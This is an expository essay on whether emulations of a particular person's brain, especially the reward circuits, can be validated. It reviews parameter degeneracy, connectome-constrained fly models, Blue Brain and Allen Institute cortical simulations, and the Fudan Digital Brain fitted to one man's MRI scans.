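| Result of the 30 searches | Spread relative to the median |
|---|---|
| Match with the scans (median 0.59) | 5% |
| Noise intensity | 41% |
| Coupling strength | 43% |
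| Regional frequencies (average) | 90% |

The same held across the whole group. Wischnewski and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation that lies between people rather than between repeated searches for one person. Reliability was good or excellent for the match scores, but for the regional frequencies it was almost always 0.4 or lower, which they class as poor. When they tried to tell men from women by the fitted frequencies, their accuracy was close to chance.

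Some of this disagreement may come from searches that stopped short of the best setting, and some from the random noise in the model. But neither would easily explain why, for many people, the 30 solutions fell into two groups that were roughly mirror images. Regions with high frequencies in one group had low frequencies in the other. The equation allows this when the delay is zero, as it was in more than half of the searches for the person in the table. Reflecting every frequency around a common midpoint then reverses all the phase differences between regions but leaves the correlations between regions practically unchanged. No number of resting scans scored this way would show which of the two solutions was right.

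The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that the good solutions lie along a continuous surface in parameter space. They suggest that this may reflect a real property of brains, in which different patterns of neural activity can lead to the same outcome. They are also not very concerned about the number of parameters, arguing that the aim is the best possible model of each individual. That is reasonable for reproducing a person's resting activity, but engineers who wanted to know how a particular region works would get a different answer each time they ran the search.

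These models are far simpler than an emulation, and resting scans contain no choices or rewards. A more detailed model would have more biology to constrain it, but also many more parameters. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews models that represent the effects of receptors explicitly, and still concludes that agreement at the whole-brain scale does not identify a unique molecular cause. An emulation's dopamine system could therefore be wrong even if its whole-brain activity looked right.

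### When the differences are harmless

If two versions of an emulation would make the same choices, work equally hard and learn the same lessons under every relevant condition, nobody needs to know which one has the woman's exact synapses. Her own synapses changed throughout her life, but she remained the same person. Prinz and colleagues likewise suggest that lobsters' stomach circuits may differ more in their parameters than in the rhythms they produce, and a lobster's stomach can work without its circuit matching another lobster's parameters.

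Gutenkunst and colleagues make a strong case for this view. One of their models describes how cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points and could not estimate any parameter to better than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about the effects of blocking part of the system, and experiments confirmed some of them. The data had fixed the stiff combinations of parameters, which were the ones that mattered for the predictions.

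Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient. To predict the activity of one protein equally well, researchers would have had to measure all 24 relevant parameters to within about 25 percent. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured precisely. An emulation project that measured most of a reward circuit carefully and guessed the rest could have the same problem.

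Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend collecting many parameter settings that all agree with the data and checking whether they make the same prediction, rather than trusting a single best fit. The engineers could do this by building a few hundred emulations that all match the woman's scans and offering each a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in 180 days. If half wait and half take the 10 dollars, the scans do not determine how patient she was. If they all wait, the remaining differences between them do not matter, at least for that choice.

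But agreement among the emulations is weak evidence if they cover too narrow a range of alternatives. If the engineers had built every emulation with a circuit that discounts exponentially, all of them would take the 10 dollars and be wrong about her. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a model with serious structural mistakes can still fit the data and make successful predictions.

The reply also depends heavily on the words "every relevant condition". In a later study of the pyloric network, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, researchers built 100 models with similar, realistic rhythms but widely different parameters. They then changed each model's parameters at random, by up to 100 percent, and recorded how often the normal rhythm survived. Some models tolerated much larger changes than others, a difference that recordings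 of their undisturbed rhythms would not have revealed.

In all 100 models, changes to the neurons' own electrical properties did more damage than changes to the synapses between them. Nobody knows whether the same is true of human reward circuits. If it is, emulation would be harder, because a connectome leaves out most of those electrical properties.

For an emulation, the relevant conditions presumably include hunger, illness, drugs, grief and years of further learning. Two emulations that respond identically to money in a quiet scanner might respond very differently to any of these. Prinz and colleagues point out that real circuits have to work under many different chemical signals, and that requiring a model to do the same could rule out many of the settings that pass in a single state. By the same reasoning, recordings from several states would probably be more useful to the engineers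 than a longer recording from one.

### What the wiring adds

The connectome removes a lot of an emulation's freedom before any fitting begins. To study how much, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used one simulated network, the teacher, as a stand-in for a real brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's complete wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how steeply each one's output rises with its input. They adjusted those properties in the student until its activity matched that of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then compared the two networks' activity in the neurons outside the sample.

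The setup resembles the engineers' problem, except that the researchers could look up the right answer. Two of their teacher networks used fruit fly connectomes, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and one from the system that tracks which way an adult fly's head is pointing.

Wiring alone often did not determine a network's activity. According to the summary of Beiran's talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), networks with the same connectome could perform the same task with different internal activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. The student network predicted the activity of the other neurons well above chance when it had the wiring and recordings from a few neurons, but it failed without the wiring.

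Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the number of neurons they needed to record depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that the neurons' activity combines. If the activity of a million neurons mostly rises and falls together, recording only a few of them might be enough. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

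This is the most encouraging result for emulation, because it suggests that the right recordings can resolve degeneracy without covering the whole brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) adds that predicting activity from wiring is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. But the student's wiring was exactly right, and the researchers matched it to the activity of individual neurons. The engineers would lack both advantages. Each patch of a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons, so two quite different patterns within the patch can produce the same signal.

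Predicting undisturbed activity is also easier than predicting the effects of an intervention. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes networks fitted to electrical recordings and then tested on optogenetic experiments, in which light switches selected neurons on or off. The generic networks that most of the field uses predicted these experiments poorly. Adding some biological constraints, such as realistic connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions in both simulated data and recordings from living mice.

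### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The digital sphinx, the worm connectome attached to a walking fly body, is an extreme case of a flexible component joined to a fixed brain. Brunton and colleagues kept the worm network's parameters fixed and trained only the parts connecting it to the fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to earn a higher score, and gave higher scores for leg movements like those of real flies.

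The digital sphinx was a response to the growing excitement about simulated flies. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the sphinx appeared two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join a fly connectome to a fly body. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might walk if connected to the body that way. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that its fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

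In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues conclude that reproducing behaviour with a heavily trained model reveals little about the biology inside it, and that modellers need detailed biological data and repeated experimental tests. The paper's three reviewers at the journal eLife broadly accepted the warning but wanted better evidence. Brunton and colleagues had not tried replacing the worm's brain with a random network, so the first reviewer asked them to do that or to shuffle the worm's connections. The reviewer also asked them to extend the warning from reinforcement learning to any model with many fitted parameters, which would include an emulation fitted to scans.

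The other two reviewers thought the worm's brain might matter. Worms move by rhythmic undulation, so the training might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to drive the fly's legs. The third reviewer suspected that the same result would be harder to get with a behaviour such as visual navigation. If so, the sphinx mainly shows that walking is an easy test. Matching a value signal might be easy too, since a network only has to produce activity that rises with the amount of money and falls with the delay.

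The third reviewer also asked how anyone would have known that the model was meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's. Engineers with an emulation of the woman would face the same problem, because nothing about it would look absurd. They could check by scrambling her connectome, as Shiu and colleagues did with their fly model, then repeating the whole fitting procedure and comparing the results. If a scrambled version of the woman's brain can match her value signals as well as the original does, her wiring contributed nothing to the match.

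## What do large brain simulations fit, and what do they keep back?

Builders of large brain models already have to decide which measurements to build in, which to fit and which to save for a test, although no project has yet simulated a particular person's motivation. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland and the Allen Institute in Seattle have produced some of the most detailed models of mammalian brain tissue. Two fly models are much simpler, and their builders fitted either very little or something other than brain recordings.

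| Model | Taken from measurements | Fitted | Left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex (Blue Brain) | Cell shapes and densities, some synapse properties | Ion channels, synapse strengths, ten numbers for missing input | Three experiments on the working network |
| Mouse thalamus (Blue Brain) | Cell shapes and densities, some synapse properties | Ion channels, other synapse properties | Seven kinds of cell and synapse data, six network behaviours |
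| Mouse visual cortex (Allen Institute) | Cell types, connection probabilities | Strengths of connections within the cortex | Electrical field recordings, until the researchers fitted those too |
| Whole fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | Connectome, typical neuron properties | One number, the effect of a single synapse | Experiments that switched neurons on with light |
| Fly motion vision (Lappalainen and colleagues) | Connectome | About 700 numbers, adjusted until the model could detect motion | Recordings from 26 published studies |

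### Freezing parameters level by level

The larger Blue Brain model covers the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from everywhere except the whiskers. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues describe it in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026). It has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, making it about 140 times the size of the project's 2015 model. Every neuron has a realistic branching shape and its own mixture of ion channels, the pores that let electrical current through the cell's membrane.

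A model with this many components could probably produce almost any pattern of activity if its builders were free to adjust all of them. Isbister and colleagues limit that freedom by preferring measured values to fitted ones. They also follow a rule they call compartmentalization, which means that once they have set a parameter at one biological level, they do not change it at a higher level.

Researchers fit single neurons first. A search program adjusts the density of each ion channel until the simulated neuron responds to injected current like neurons recorded in brain slices. The researchers then copy these densities to other neurons of the same electrical type and discard any whose behaviour is, on average, more than two standard deviations from the recordings.

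The researchers fit the synapses next. For each type of connection with slice recordings, they simulate 50 connected pairs of neurons, make the first neuron in each pair fire 35 times, and measure the response in the second. They adjust the synapse's strength and the number of transmitter packets it has ready until the average response and its variability match the recordings.

After that, the synapses stay fixed, so the researchers can't weaken them if the assembled network fires too much. Network activity can therefore expose a mistake at a lower level, which it couldn't do if every level remained adjustable. In the earlier odds calculation, freezing lowers the chance that a wrong model will match.

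The first network simulations produced no activity because the simulated tissue was cut off from the rest of the brain. Isbister and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a smaller block of about 210,000 neurons, which was missing roughly seven synapses for every one present. To replace the missing input, they injected a fluctuating signal into every cell body. The model's ten free parameters at the network level control this signal. Nine set its average strength, one for each group of neurons defined by layer and by whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, and the tenth sets how noisy it is.

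An algorithm adjusted the injected signal until each group fired at a target rate. The groups that needed the most input were those missing the most synapses, according to a separate anatomical estimate. The algorithm had not used that estimate, so the agreement is some evidence that the injected signal stands in for missing connections and isn't just compensating for errors elsewhere.

The researchers did not always follow their rule. They had no direct measurements for one connection from the thalamus to the cortex, and would normally have averaged the values of similar connections. Instead, they used the highest value because of the firing rates they saw at a later stage of modelling. They also checked the synapse strengths against the same slice recordings they had used to set them, explaining that such recordings are scarce. The resulting correlation of 0.99 across 27 comparisons shows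 that the fitting worked, but does not test the synapses.

### Five experiments, two of them for calibration

Isbister and colleagues recreated five laboratory experiments and describe the set as strong validation, but they also report using two of the five for calibration. One of these two measured the cortex's response when an anaesthetised rat's whisker was moved, and the other measured it when an awake mouse touched an object with its whiskers.

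For the first of these, the researchers simulated 72 combinations of four settings: the calcium level around the cells (which affects how reliably synapses transmit), the noisiness of the missing input, the target firing rate, and the share of thalamic fibres that the stimulus activated. They kept the 21 combinations in which the response began and faded at roughly the right times. Even these had some errors, such as inhibitory neurons in layer 4 responding later than they do in animals. A mismatch that remains after calibration is informative because the researchers had a chance to remove it and could not.

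They then chose one combination for the other three experiments. One of these reproduced a laboratory study that had used light to silence layer 4 of the cortex during whisker stimulation and found that neurons in the layers above responded less. Isbister and colleagues adjusted the simulated light until it lowered the voltage of layer 4 neurons by about 10 millivolts, as in the animals. Responses in the layers above fell too. The fitted and tested quantities were in different layers, so the fit and the test were clearly separate, although most models in which layer 4 excites its neighbours would probably have passed. The researchers also cut only the simulated connections from layer 4 to the layers above, which the laboratory could not do, and found almost the same reduction. This result is a prediction for future experiments.

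Another laboratory had shown mice striped patterns of varying contrast while using light to activate one type of inhibitory neuron. Isbister and colleagues needed more calibration to simulate this experiment. They ran 45 simulations to find inputs that gave strong responses which rose with contrast and then levelled off, so these features cannot count as a success. The model's match to the effect of the light can count as one, because the light reduced the responses of the main excitatory neurons to contrast and increased those of the inhibitory neurons, as it had in the mice. Other details did not match. The mice had a second type of inhibitory neuron that responded reliably to contrast, and the model had none.

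The last experiment measured how well inhibitory neurons pick up signals from excitatory ones. The original researchers stimulated ten neurons in brain slices and found a readable signal. Isbister and colleagues simulated conditions in a living brain, expected substantially different results, and found little signal until they stimulated many more neurons. Because they expected a mismatch, it can hardly count against the model, so this experiment is better evidence of what the model predicts than of whether it is right.

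### The objection about overall drive

In the published reviews of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, an eLife reviewer disputed the claim that a single set of parameters reproduces all these results. The reviewer objected that the researchers varied the network's overall stimulation, which influenced the results. Higher stimulation produced more realistic firing rates in some cases but also tended to push the network into synchronised bursts resembling epilepsy.

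The adjustable level is the target firing rate. Electrodes detect neurons that fire often more easily than those that fire rarely, so published firing rates are too high by an unknown factor. Isbister and colleagues therefore tried targets from 10 to 100 percent of the published rates. They told the reviewer that the setting represents this bias. An earlier estimate had put the true rates at 10 to 30 percent of the published ones, and the model responded realistically to whisker stimuli at targets between 10 and 50 percent. They added that they ran the later experiments at a single setting, 30 percent. After the revisions, the reviewer wrote that the limitations "mostly remain" but that the paper now acknowledged them much better.

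The reply is convincing for the three later experiments, which shared one setting. Isbister and colleagues also cite their own study with simulated electrodes, which pointed to about 30 percent, but those electrodes recorded from this same model, so the study provides less independent support than the earlier estimate. The setting also failed in the model of the whole region, which fell into bursting with a 30 percent target. The highest stable target was 25 percent. The researchers interpret this as a prediction that the real region cannot sustain higher rates. But they had kept the injected input from the smaller block while adding 45 percent more synapses per neuron, so too much excitation could also explain the bursting.

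In a further experiment with the model, Isbister and colleagues rewired the inhibitory neurons to follow patterns seen in a mouse connectome, then recalibrated the synapses and the injected input to bring the network back to its target firing rates. After this recalibration, firing rates at rest could no longer be used to tell which wiring was right. The response to a whisker stimulus could still be used for this, because the rewired network responded more strongly in the upper layers and more slowly in every layer.

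An adjustable input is mainly a nuisance in a model of touch, but in a model of a reward circuit, turning it up might make the simulated person want everything more. If the engineers from the opening case adjusted this input to match the size of the woman's value signals, they would be directly fitting the strength of her motivation. An emulation of the whole brain would not need a substitute for missing regions, but it would still need one for the body, including hunger and hormones.

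### Listing the withheld data

A smaller Blue Brain model is better documented. In *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*, Iavarone, Simko and colleagues (2023) modelled about 14,000 neurons in the mouse thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, and in the thin layer of inhibitory neurons around it. Their methods section separately lists the data they used to build the model, the data they withheld for validation, and the network behaviours they checked at the end.

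Several of the splits between fitting and test data are easy to copy. The researchers fitted each neuron's ion channels to its responses to sudden steps of current, then tested it with gradually rising and noisy currents. They fitted synapses using data from some pairs of neurons and tested the strength of the response in other pairs. For gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, they assumed that 30 percent of contacts between inhibitory neurons contain a junction, because that gave the right average number of linked neurons. The fall in the number of links with distance, which they had not fitted, agreed with experiments.

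The lists of fitted and withheld data overlap. The number of synapses per connection is listed as withheld, and the researchers tested it against another team's reconstruction of a single mouse neuron. But they had also used the variability of synapse counts from that reconstruction to decide which contacts in the model should become synapses. This leakage is easy to miss because the fitted number and the tested distribution have different names, even though they come from the same cell.

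The most impressive test concerns sleep spindles, which are bursts of rhythmic brain activity that swell and fade. Earlier modellers had often tuned their networks to produce spindles. Iavarone and colleagues fitted only cells and synapses. When they then imitated the slow rise and fall of cortical activity during sleep, spindle-like rhythms appeared. Scientists had known about spindles for decades, but the spindles are still use-novel because they were not used to fit the model.

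The modelers still had some freedom in choosing the simulation's conditions. In one set of experiments, clear oscillations lasting at least half a second appeared only when the inhibitory neurons' resting voltage was below about −75 millivolts and the relay neurons' voltage was above that. This fits what researchers know about the transition to sleep. The modelers published maps of the whole range, including the conditions under which the rhythm failed. If they had reported only the voltages that worked, the spindles would have been much weaker evidence.

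An emulation team could use the same approach for motivation, fitting cells and synapses without any value signals and then checking whether activity that tracks subjective value appears. They would have to specify the simulated person's hunger, tiredness and recent history before looking at the result.

### A model that matched spikes and failed on currents

Billeh and colleagues published the Allen Institute's model of the mouse's primary visual cortex in 2020. The model has about 230,000 neurons in 17 classes, according to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, and comes in detailed and simplified versions with identical connections. The team took connection probabilities, synapse strengths and delays from what *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) calls a thorough survey of the literature. Visual input comes from 17,400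 simulated thalamic cells, which turn any film into spikes. Researchers can therefore show the model and a mouse the same film and compare them directly, as *Brain Modeling ToolKit* explains.

Isbister and colleagues note that the team adjusted the strengths of connections within the cortex until the model matched recorded firing rates. The tuned model reproduced how neurons respond to moving stripes, including their preferences for certain directions. This left open whether it would also match a kind of recording that nobody had used to tune it.

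*Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources* (Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues, 2023) compares a brain simulation with electrical recordings. An electrode in the brain picks up sharp spikes from nearby neurons and a slower voltage, the local field potential, which comes mostly from currents at synapses. By comparing the slow voltage at many depths, researchers can map where current flows into and out of neurons. The physics connecting neurons to these signals is well understood, so the forward model, which calculates the signals that the simulated neurons would produce, is comparatively trustworthy.

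The researchers used recordings from 44 mice shown a bright flash and extracted the pattern that best summarised them. They measured how far each mouse and each version of the model was from this pattern as the "work" needed to move the inward and outward currents in one map until they matched the other. They scaled these distances so that the least typical mouse scored 1.

| Version of the model | Firing rates after the flash | Distance from the typical current pattern |
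|---|---|---|
| Original | Two of five cell groups outside the usual range for mice | 1.84 |
| Connection strengths refitted to firing rates | No group outside the usual range | 1.26 |
| Feedback added and some synapses moved | All groups within the range for mice | 0.41 |

The second version of the model, which Rimehaug and colleagues had refitted to firing rates recorded after the same flash, succeeded on those rates but failed on a second kind of recording. Its pattern of currents was still further from the typical pattern than any mouse's was. The original model's score does not settle whether a model tuned to firing rates can fail in this way, because the researchers had tuned it to other stimuli and it already had some firing rates wrong.

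To repair it, they had to add the signals that the primary visual cortex receives back from higher visual areas, which the model had left out entirely. This omission had not been apparent from the firing rates alone. For the feedback signals, they used spikes recorded in one higher visual area, and they placed the incoming synapses according to anatomical studies. They also moved the excitatory synapses on some layer 6 neurons closer to the cell body and rescaled several connection strengths to keep the firing rates realistic.

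The reason is degeneracy. When Rimehaug and colleagues moved all the excitatory synapses on certain layer 4 neurons to the branches at the base of the cell, those neurons' contribution to the current pattern roughly doubled, while their firing barely changed. Changing synapse strengths altered firing a lot and the current pattern very little. Synapse placement is therefore a sloppy direction, meaning the data constrain it poorly, when researchers have only spikes, but adding currents makes it stiff.

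The researchers used the current pattern to repair the model, which made the pattern calibration data, so the final score of 0.41 measures fit. They also tested the repaired model with moving stripes and found that the neurons had kept their preferred directions, so the repairs had not undone that earlier success. They made a new prediction that if an experimenter silences the higher visual areas 60 milliseconds after a flash, the outward current in layer 4 should turn inward. They do not think their solution is unique, but they could not search automatically for others because simulating one second of activity took about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores.

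In *The scientific case for brain simulations*, Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argue that simulations should predict several kinds of signal at once, since a wrong model that matches one may fail on another. This gives the engineers in the opening case a reason to fit one kind of recording of the woman's brain and reserve another as a test. But most recordings of value signals are BOLD scans, and Einevoll and colleagues noted that nobody yet had a mechanistic forward model from individual neurons to the BOLD signal. A mismatch with the woman's scans might therefore come only from errors in the simulated blood flow.

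### Two ways to fit less in a fly

The fly models avoid much of this trouble because their builders had a connectome. Shiu and colleagues had to fit only one parameter.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues had many more unknowns in their model of 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome supplied the wiring, but they still had to find about 700 parameters for how fast each type of neuron responds and how strong each type of connection is. They used deep learning to adjust these parameters until the network could work out how things were moving in short films, without fitting them to recordings of neurons. They then compared the simulated neurons with recordings from 26 published studies and found good agreement, including for the neurons that signal the direction of motion.

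The researchers did not use recordings of neural activity to set any of the model's parameters, so they could use every published recording as a test. They already knew that this circuit detects motion, which guided their choice of task. But a network can detect motion in many ways, and the training did not reward it for using the same neurons as a fly.

An emulation team could try to copy this strategy by training a simulated reward circuit to reproduce the woman's choices and then testing it against her scans. This would be better than fitting the circuit to the scans, but the test would be less independent of the training than it was in the fly. Researchers can record how a fly's neuron responds to movement without knowing anything about the fly's behaviour, whereas the woman's choices help define her value signal. Any part of the trained emulation that tracked the values her choices revealed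 would correlate with that signal, whether or not it worked like her brain.

### Standard tests

Each of these teams chose its own tests and definition of success. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems, but they report that the first standard benchmarks have appeared. In these benchmarks, a model predicts future neural activity from past recordings and a connectome.

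Software for standard tests also exists. SciUnit, a framework written in the programming language Python, turns each test into a small program. The program contains an experimental observation, such as the average firing rate of a type of neuron and how much it varies. It specifies what a model must be able to do to take the test, for example accept an injected current and report its spikes. It then runs the model, extracts the matching prediction and calculates a score. A common choice is

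z = (model's value − average of the recordings) / standard deviation of the recordings

If recorded neurons fire 8 times per second on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a model that fires 11 times per second has a z-score of 1.5. Because the test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, researchers can apply it to models with entirely different internal workings and rerun it whenever someone changes the code.

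NetworkUnit extends SciUnit to the activity of whole networks. It compares features such as the spread of firing rates across neurons, the regularity of their spikes and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. It can also compare two simulations with each other, and its developers demonstrated this with a single network model run on two different computer systems. Agreement between two simulations is closer to verification than to validation, since the comparison involves no data from a brain.

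Whether a model passes also depends on where researchers set the pass mark. Iavarone and colleagues accepted a fitted neuron if every feature had a z-score below 3. When they transferred its ion channels to neurons of other shapes, they allowed up to 5 standard deviations from the fitted example, and relaxed some limits further after inspecting the results, to keep enough variety in the network. These choices are sensible for building a thalamus model, but in a test of whether an emulation has preserved someone's motivation, the developers should not be able to change the pass mark after seeing the score.

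A test program also cannot detect whether a model's builders used the test data. The rat model's synapses, for example, would score very well on a test made from the slice recordings used to set their strengths. A test suite for emulations would therefore need to record, beside each score, every use of the test data, much as Iavarone and colleagues did in their lists. Those uses include running the suite to choose between versions of a model.

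### From a typical animal to a particular person

All three mammal models combine data from many animals to represent a typical one. Isbister and colleagues filled gaps in their model of a young rat with data from mice and adult rats, and compared its activity mostly with recordings from the whisker area, which the model does not include. The eLife reviewer criticised this, and Isbister and colleagues agreed it was a weakness. They also point out that all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits in a recent review mix sources in some way. Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets combining wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare.

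Rimehaug and colleagues judged their model by whether it fell within the range of variation among mice, which is a fair standard for a model of mouse visual cortex. By the same standard, an emulation of the woman would pass if its value signals fell within the normal range for humans, but so would an emulation of almost anybody else. A test of whether the emulation is her has to compare its errors with the variation between her own repeated recordings, and with how well other people's data fit.

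Freezing parameters by level could still help. The engineers could set the properties of cells and synapses first and keep them fixed when they reached the value signals. But researchers measure synapse strengths in living tissue, so after the woman's death the engineers would have to take most of these values from other people, perhaps from samples removed during surgery. If the frozen emulation then failed to match her value signals, the cause might be an error in the model or a real difference between her and the donors. To capture that difference, the engineers would have to unfreeze some parameters and fit them to some of her recordings. Models of individual people that start from their own scans also need personal data, but have much less biological detail to freeze.

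The most convincing tests in this group of models depended on experiments with living animals. Shiu and colleagues could test their predictions in the laboratory, and someone can still silence a mouse's higher visual areas to check the prediction about layer 4. Nobody could run a new experiment on the woman, so the engineers could find out how her reward system responded to a drug, a long fast or an unfamiliar kind of choice only if someone had recorded it while she was alive.

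## What have models fitted to one person's scans shown?

Nobody has yet fitted a brain model to one person's value signals, but researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have come fairly close. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) describe the Digital Brain, a simulation of up to 86 billion neurons that they built from one man's MRI scans. They fitted it to his brain activity, then used it to predict how pleasant he had found 30 pictures. Researchers often infer subjective value from such ratings, so the study is closer than any of the animal models to what the engineers in the opening case want to do.

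### Building the Digital Brain

The man was Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The researchers divided the image of his brain into 23,863 small cubes, or voxels, and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a diffusion scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by the movement of water along them, to set the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. Such a scan can't show which way a bundle carries signals.

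Much of the model comes from sources other than Feng. The wiring within each patch of cortex follows anatomical measurements from cats, and published PET scans helped to set the balance between local and long-range connections. The model has four types of synapse, none of which uses dopamine. Each neuron in its cortex receives about 1,000 connections, though the researchers note that a real one can receive as many as 10,000. They also left out signal delays, learning and many types of receptor.

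Simulating one second of brain activity in the full network of 86 billion neurons took at least 65 seconds on 14,012 graphics processors. Lu and colleagues fitted a much smaller version, with 200 million neurons and about 100 connections per neuron, then transferred the fitted values to the full network, which produced very similar BOLD signals. Matching Feng's scans therefore did not require 86 billion neurons, and the match can't show that the additional neurons behave like his.

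### Correcting the model at every scan

The researchers fitted the model by data assimilation, a method also used in weather forecasting that updates a running model each time a new measurement arrives. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) set out the algorithm in a supplement to the preprint of the same title.

At rest, they adjusted the maximum conductance of the model's fast excitatory synapses, which determines how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron. Each neuron has its own value, and with 200 million neurons there were far too many to estimate one by one. They assumed instead that neurons of the same type in the same voxel draw their conductances from a shared distribution, and estimated only the settings of that distribution. For each new scan, the procedure is roughly as follows:

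1. Run many copies of the model, each with slightly different conductances, for the 0.8 seconds between scans.
2. Use a forward model of blood flow to turn each copy's firing rates into a predicted BOLD signal.
3. Compare the predictions with the scan that has just arrived.
4. Correct each copy's activity and conductances in the direction that reduces the mismatch.
5. Store the new conductances and continue from the corrected state.

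For one voxel and one conductance, the correction in the fourth step has this simplified form:

New conductance = old conductance + K × (measured BOLD − predicted BOLD)

K = covariance of conductance and predicted BOLD / (variance of predicted BOLD + variance of measurement noise)

The covariance and the variance of the predictions come from comparing the copies. Suppose copies with higher conductances tend to predict stronger signals, with a covariance of 0.5. If the predictions have a variance of 4 and the measurement noise has a variance of 1, K is 0.1. When the scan is 2 units above a copy's prediction, that copy's conductance rises by 0.2. If the next scan is below the copy's prediction, the conductance falls. The full algorithm does this for every voxel and blends each voxel's correction with corrections based on the others.

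The forward model uses the same blood-flow constants everywhere in the brain. A scan determines only the product of neural response and blood response, so if blood flow in Feng's striatum responds more strongly than average, the procedure will attribute the difference to his synapses.

By the last scan, the researchers have stored a set of synaptic conductances for every 0.8 seconds. They then run the simulation again, giving the synapses at each moment the values stored for that moment. The second run needs no scans, because the stored values already contain the information the first run took from the scans.

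Lu and colleagues also checked the accuracy of their code. A small test network produced identical spike times on graphics processors and ordinary processors. Neuron voltages computed with time steps of 1 millisecond and 0.001 milliseconds differed by around 5 percent over one second. They call these checks validation, but both are verification in the sense used here. The numerical error grows in longer runs, but they consider it acceptable because a new scan arrives every 0.8 seconds and corrects the simulation. An emulation running without a scanner would not get those corrections.

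### What the resting score measures

Feng lay at rest for 400 scans, or a little over five minutes. The correlation between his signals and the simulated ones, averaged over all voxels, was 0.93.

A correlation that high is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had estimated the replayed series from the scans they were trying to match. Activity at rest rises and falls unpredictably, and the simulation must get the timing from that series, since its neurons receive only random noise from outside at rest and Lu and colleagues assume that the conductances alone drive the network.

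They argue that the shared distributions solve the problem of overfitting by greatly reducing the number of quantities to estimate. This is less convincing because they estimated each quantity repeatedly rather than once. The data contain about 9.5 million measurements (23,863 voxels times 400 scans), and a series with even one adjustable value per voxel per scan has just as many numbers. The algorithm does limit how far each value can move at a time, but the conductances still work less like lasting properties of Feng's synapses than like settings adjusted repeatedly to keep the model close to the data.

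The scoring is also generous. The simulated signal trails the real one because the algorithm can respond to a mismatch only after it appears. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers shift the simulated signal by two scans, which they chose because it gave the highest average correlation at rest. After that shift, a program that only repeated each scan two scans late would score a perfect 1. Without the shift, it would score about 0.82, assuming the signal is spread evenly across the frequencies the researchers kept.

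The 0.93 shows that a network of 200 million spiking neurons can be steered along a recorded path, which is an engineering achievement. It does not show that the network would have followed that path without steering. A harder test would be to fit the conductances to the first half of the recording, freeze them, and let the model run. It couldn't be expected to predict the exact timing of later fluctuations, but it could be scored on which regions rise and fall together, as in the resting models of Wischnewski and colleagues.

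### From the visual cortex to the rest of the brain

In the picture task, Feng looked at a picture for three seconds, then had four seconds to rate how pleasant it was, from 0 to 10. The Digital Brain has no eyes, so the researchers used data assimilation to work out what electrical current, injected into the model's primary visual cortex, would reproduce the scans of Feng's visual cortex during the task. They kept the parameters from the resting model everywhere else, then injected the current and let the activity spread.

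| Comparison with Feng's scans | Average correlation | Scans already used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, whole brain | 0.93 | The same scans |
| Task, primary visual cortex | 0.98 | The same scans |
| Task, whole brain | 0.53 | Task scans of the visual cortex only |
| Task, cerebellum | 0.79 | Task scans of the visual cortex only |
| Task, subcortex | 0.37 | Task scans of the visual cortex only |
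| Task, brainstem | 0.35 | Task scans of the visual cortex only |

The scores outside the visual cortex are much better evidence than the 0.93 or the 0.98, because the researchers did not fit those regions to the task scans and they kept the two-scan shift they had chosen using the resting scans.

It is still hard to tell how good a score of 0.53 is. Signals in different parts of a real brain tend to move together, partly because new pictures, breathing and head movements each affect many regions at once. If every region of the model merely repeated the signal from the visual cortex, the model's score would equal the average correlation between the visual cortex and the rest of the brain in Feng's real scans. Lu and colleagues do not report that correlation. If it were 0.5, the simulated wiring would have added almost nothing.

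They do offer some evidence that the wiring matters. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.678 across regions. They take this as a sign that the brain's architecture may guide the spread of activity. But strongly connected regions probably also resemble the visual cortex more closely in the real brain, so the same pattern could appear even if activity spread in a very crude way. Shuffling the simulated connections, as Shiu and colleagues did in their fly model, would help settle whether the wiring matters.

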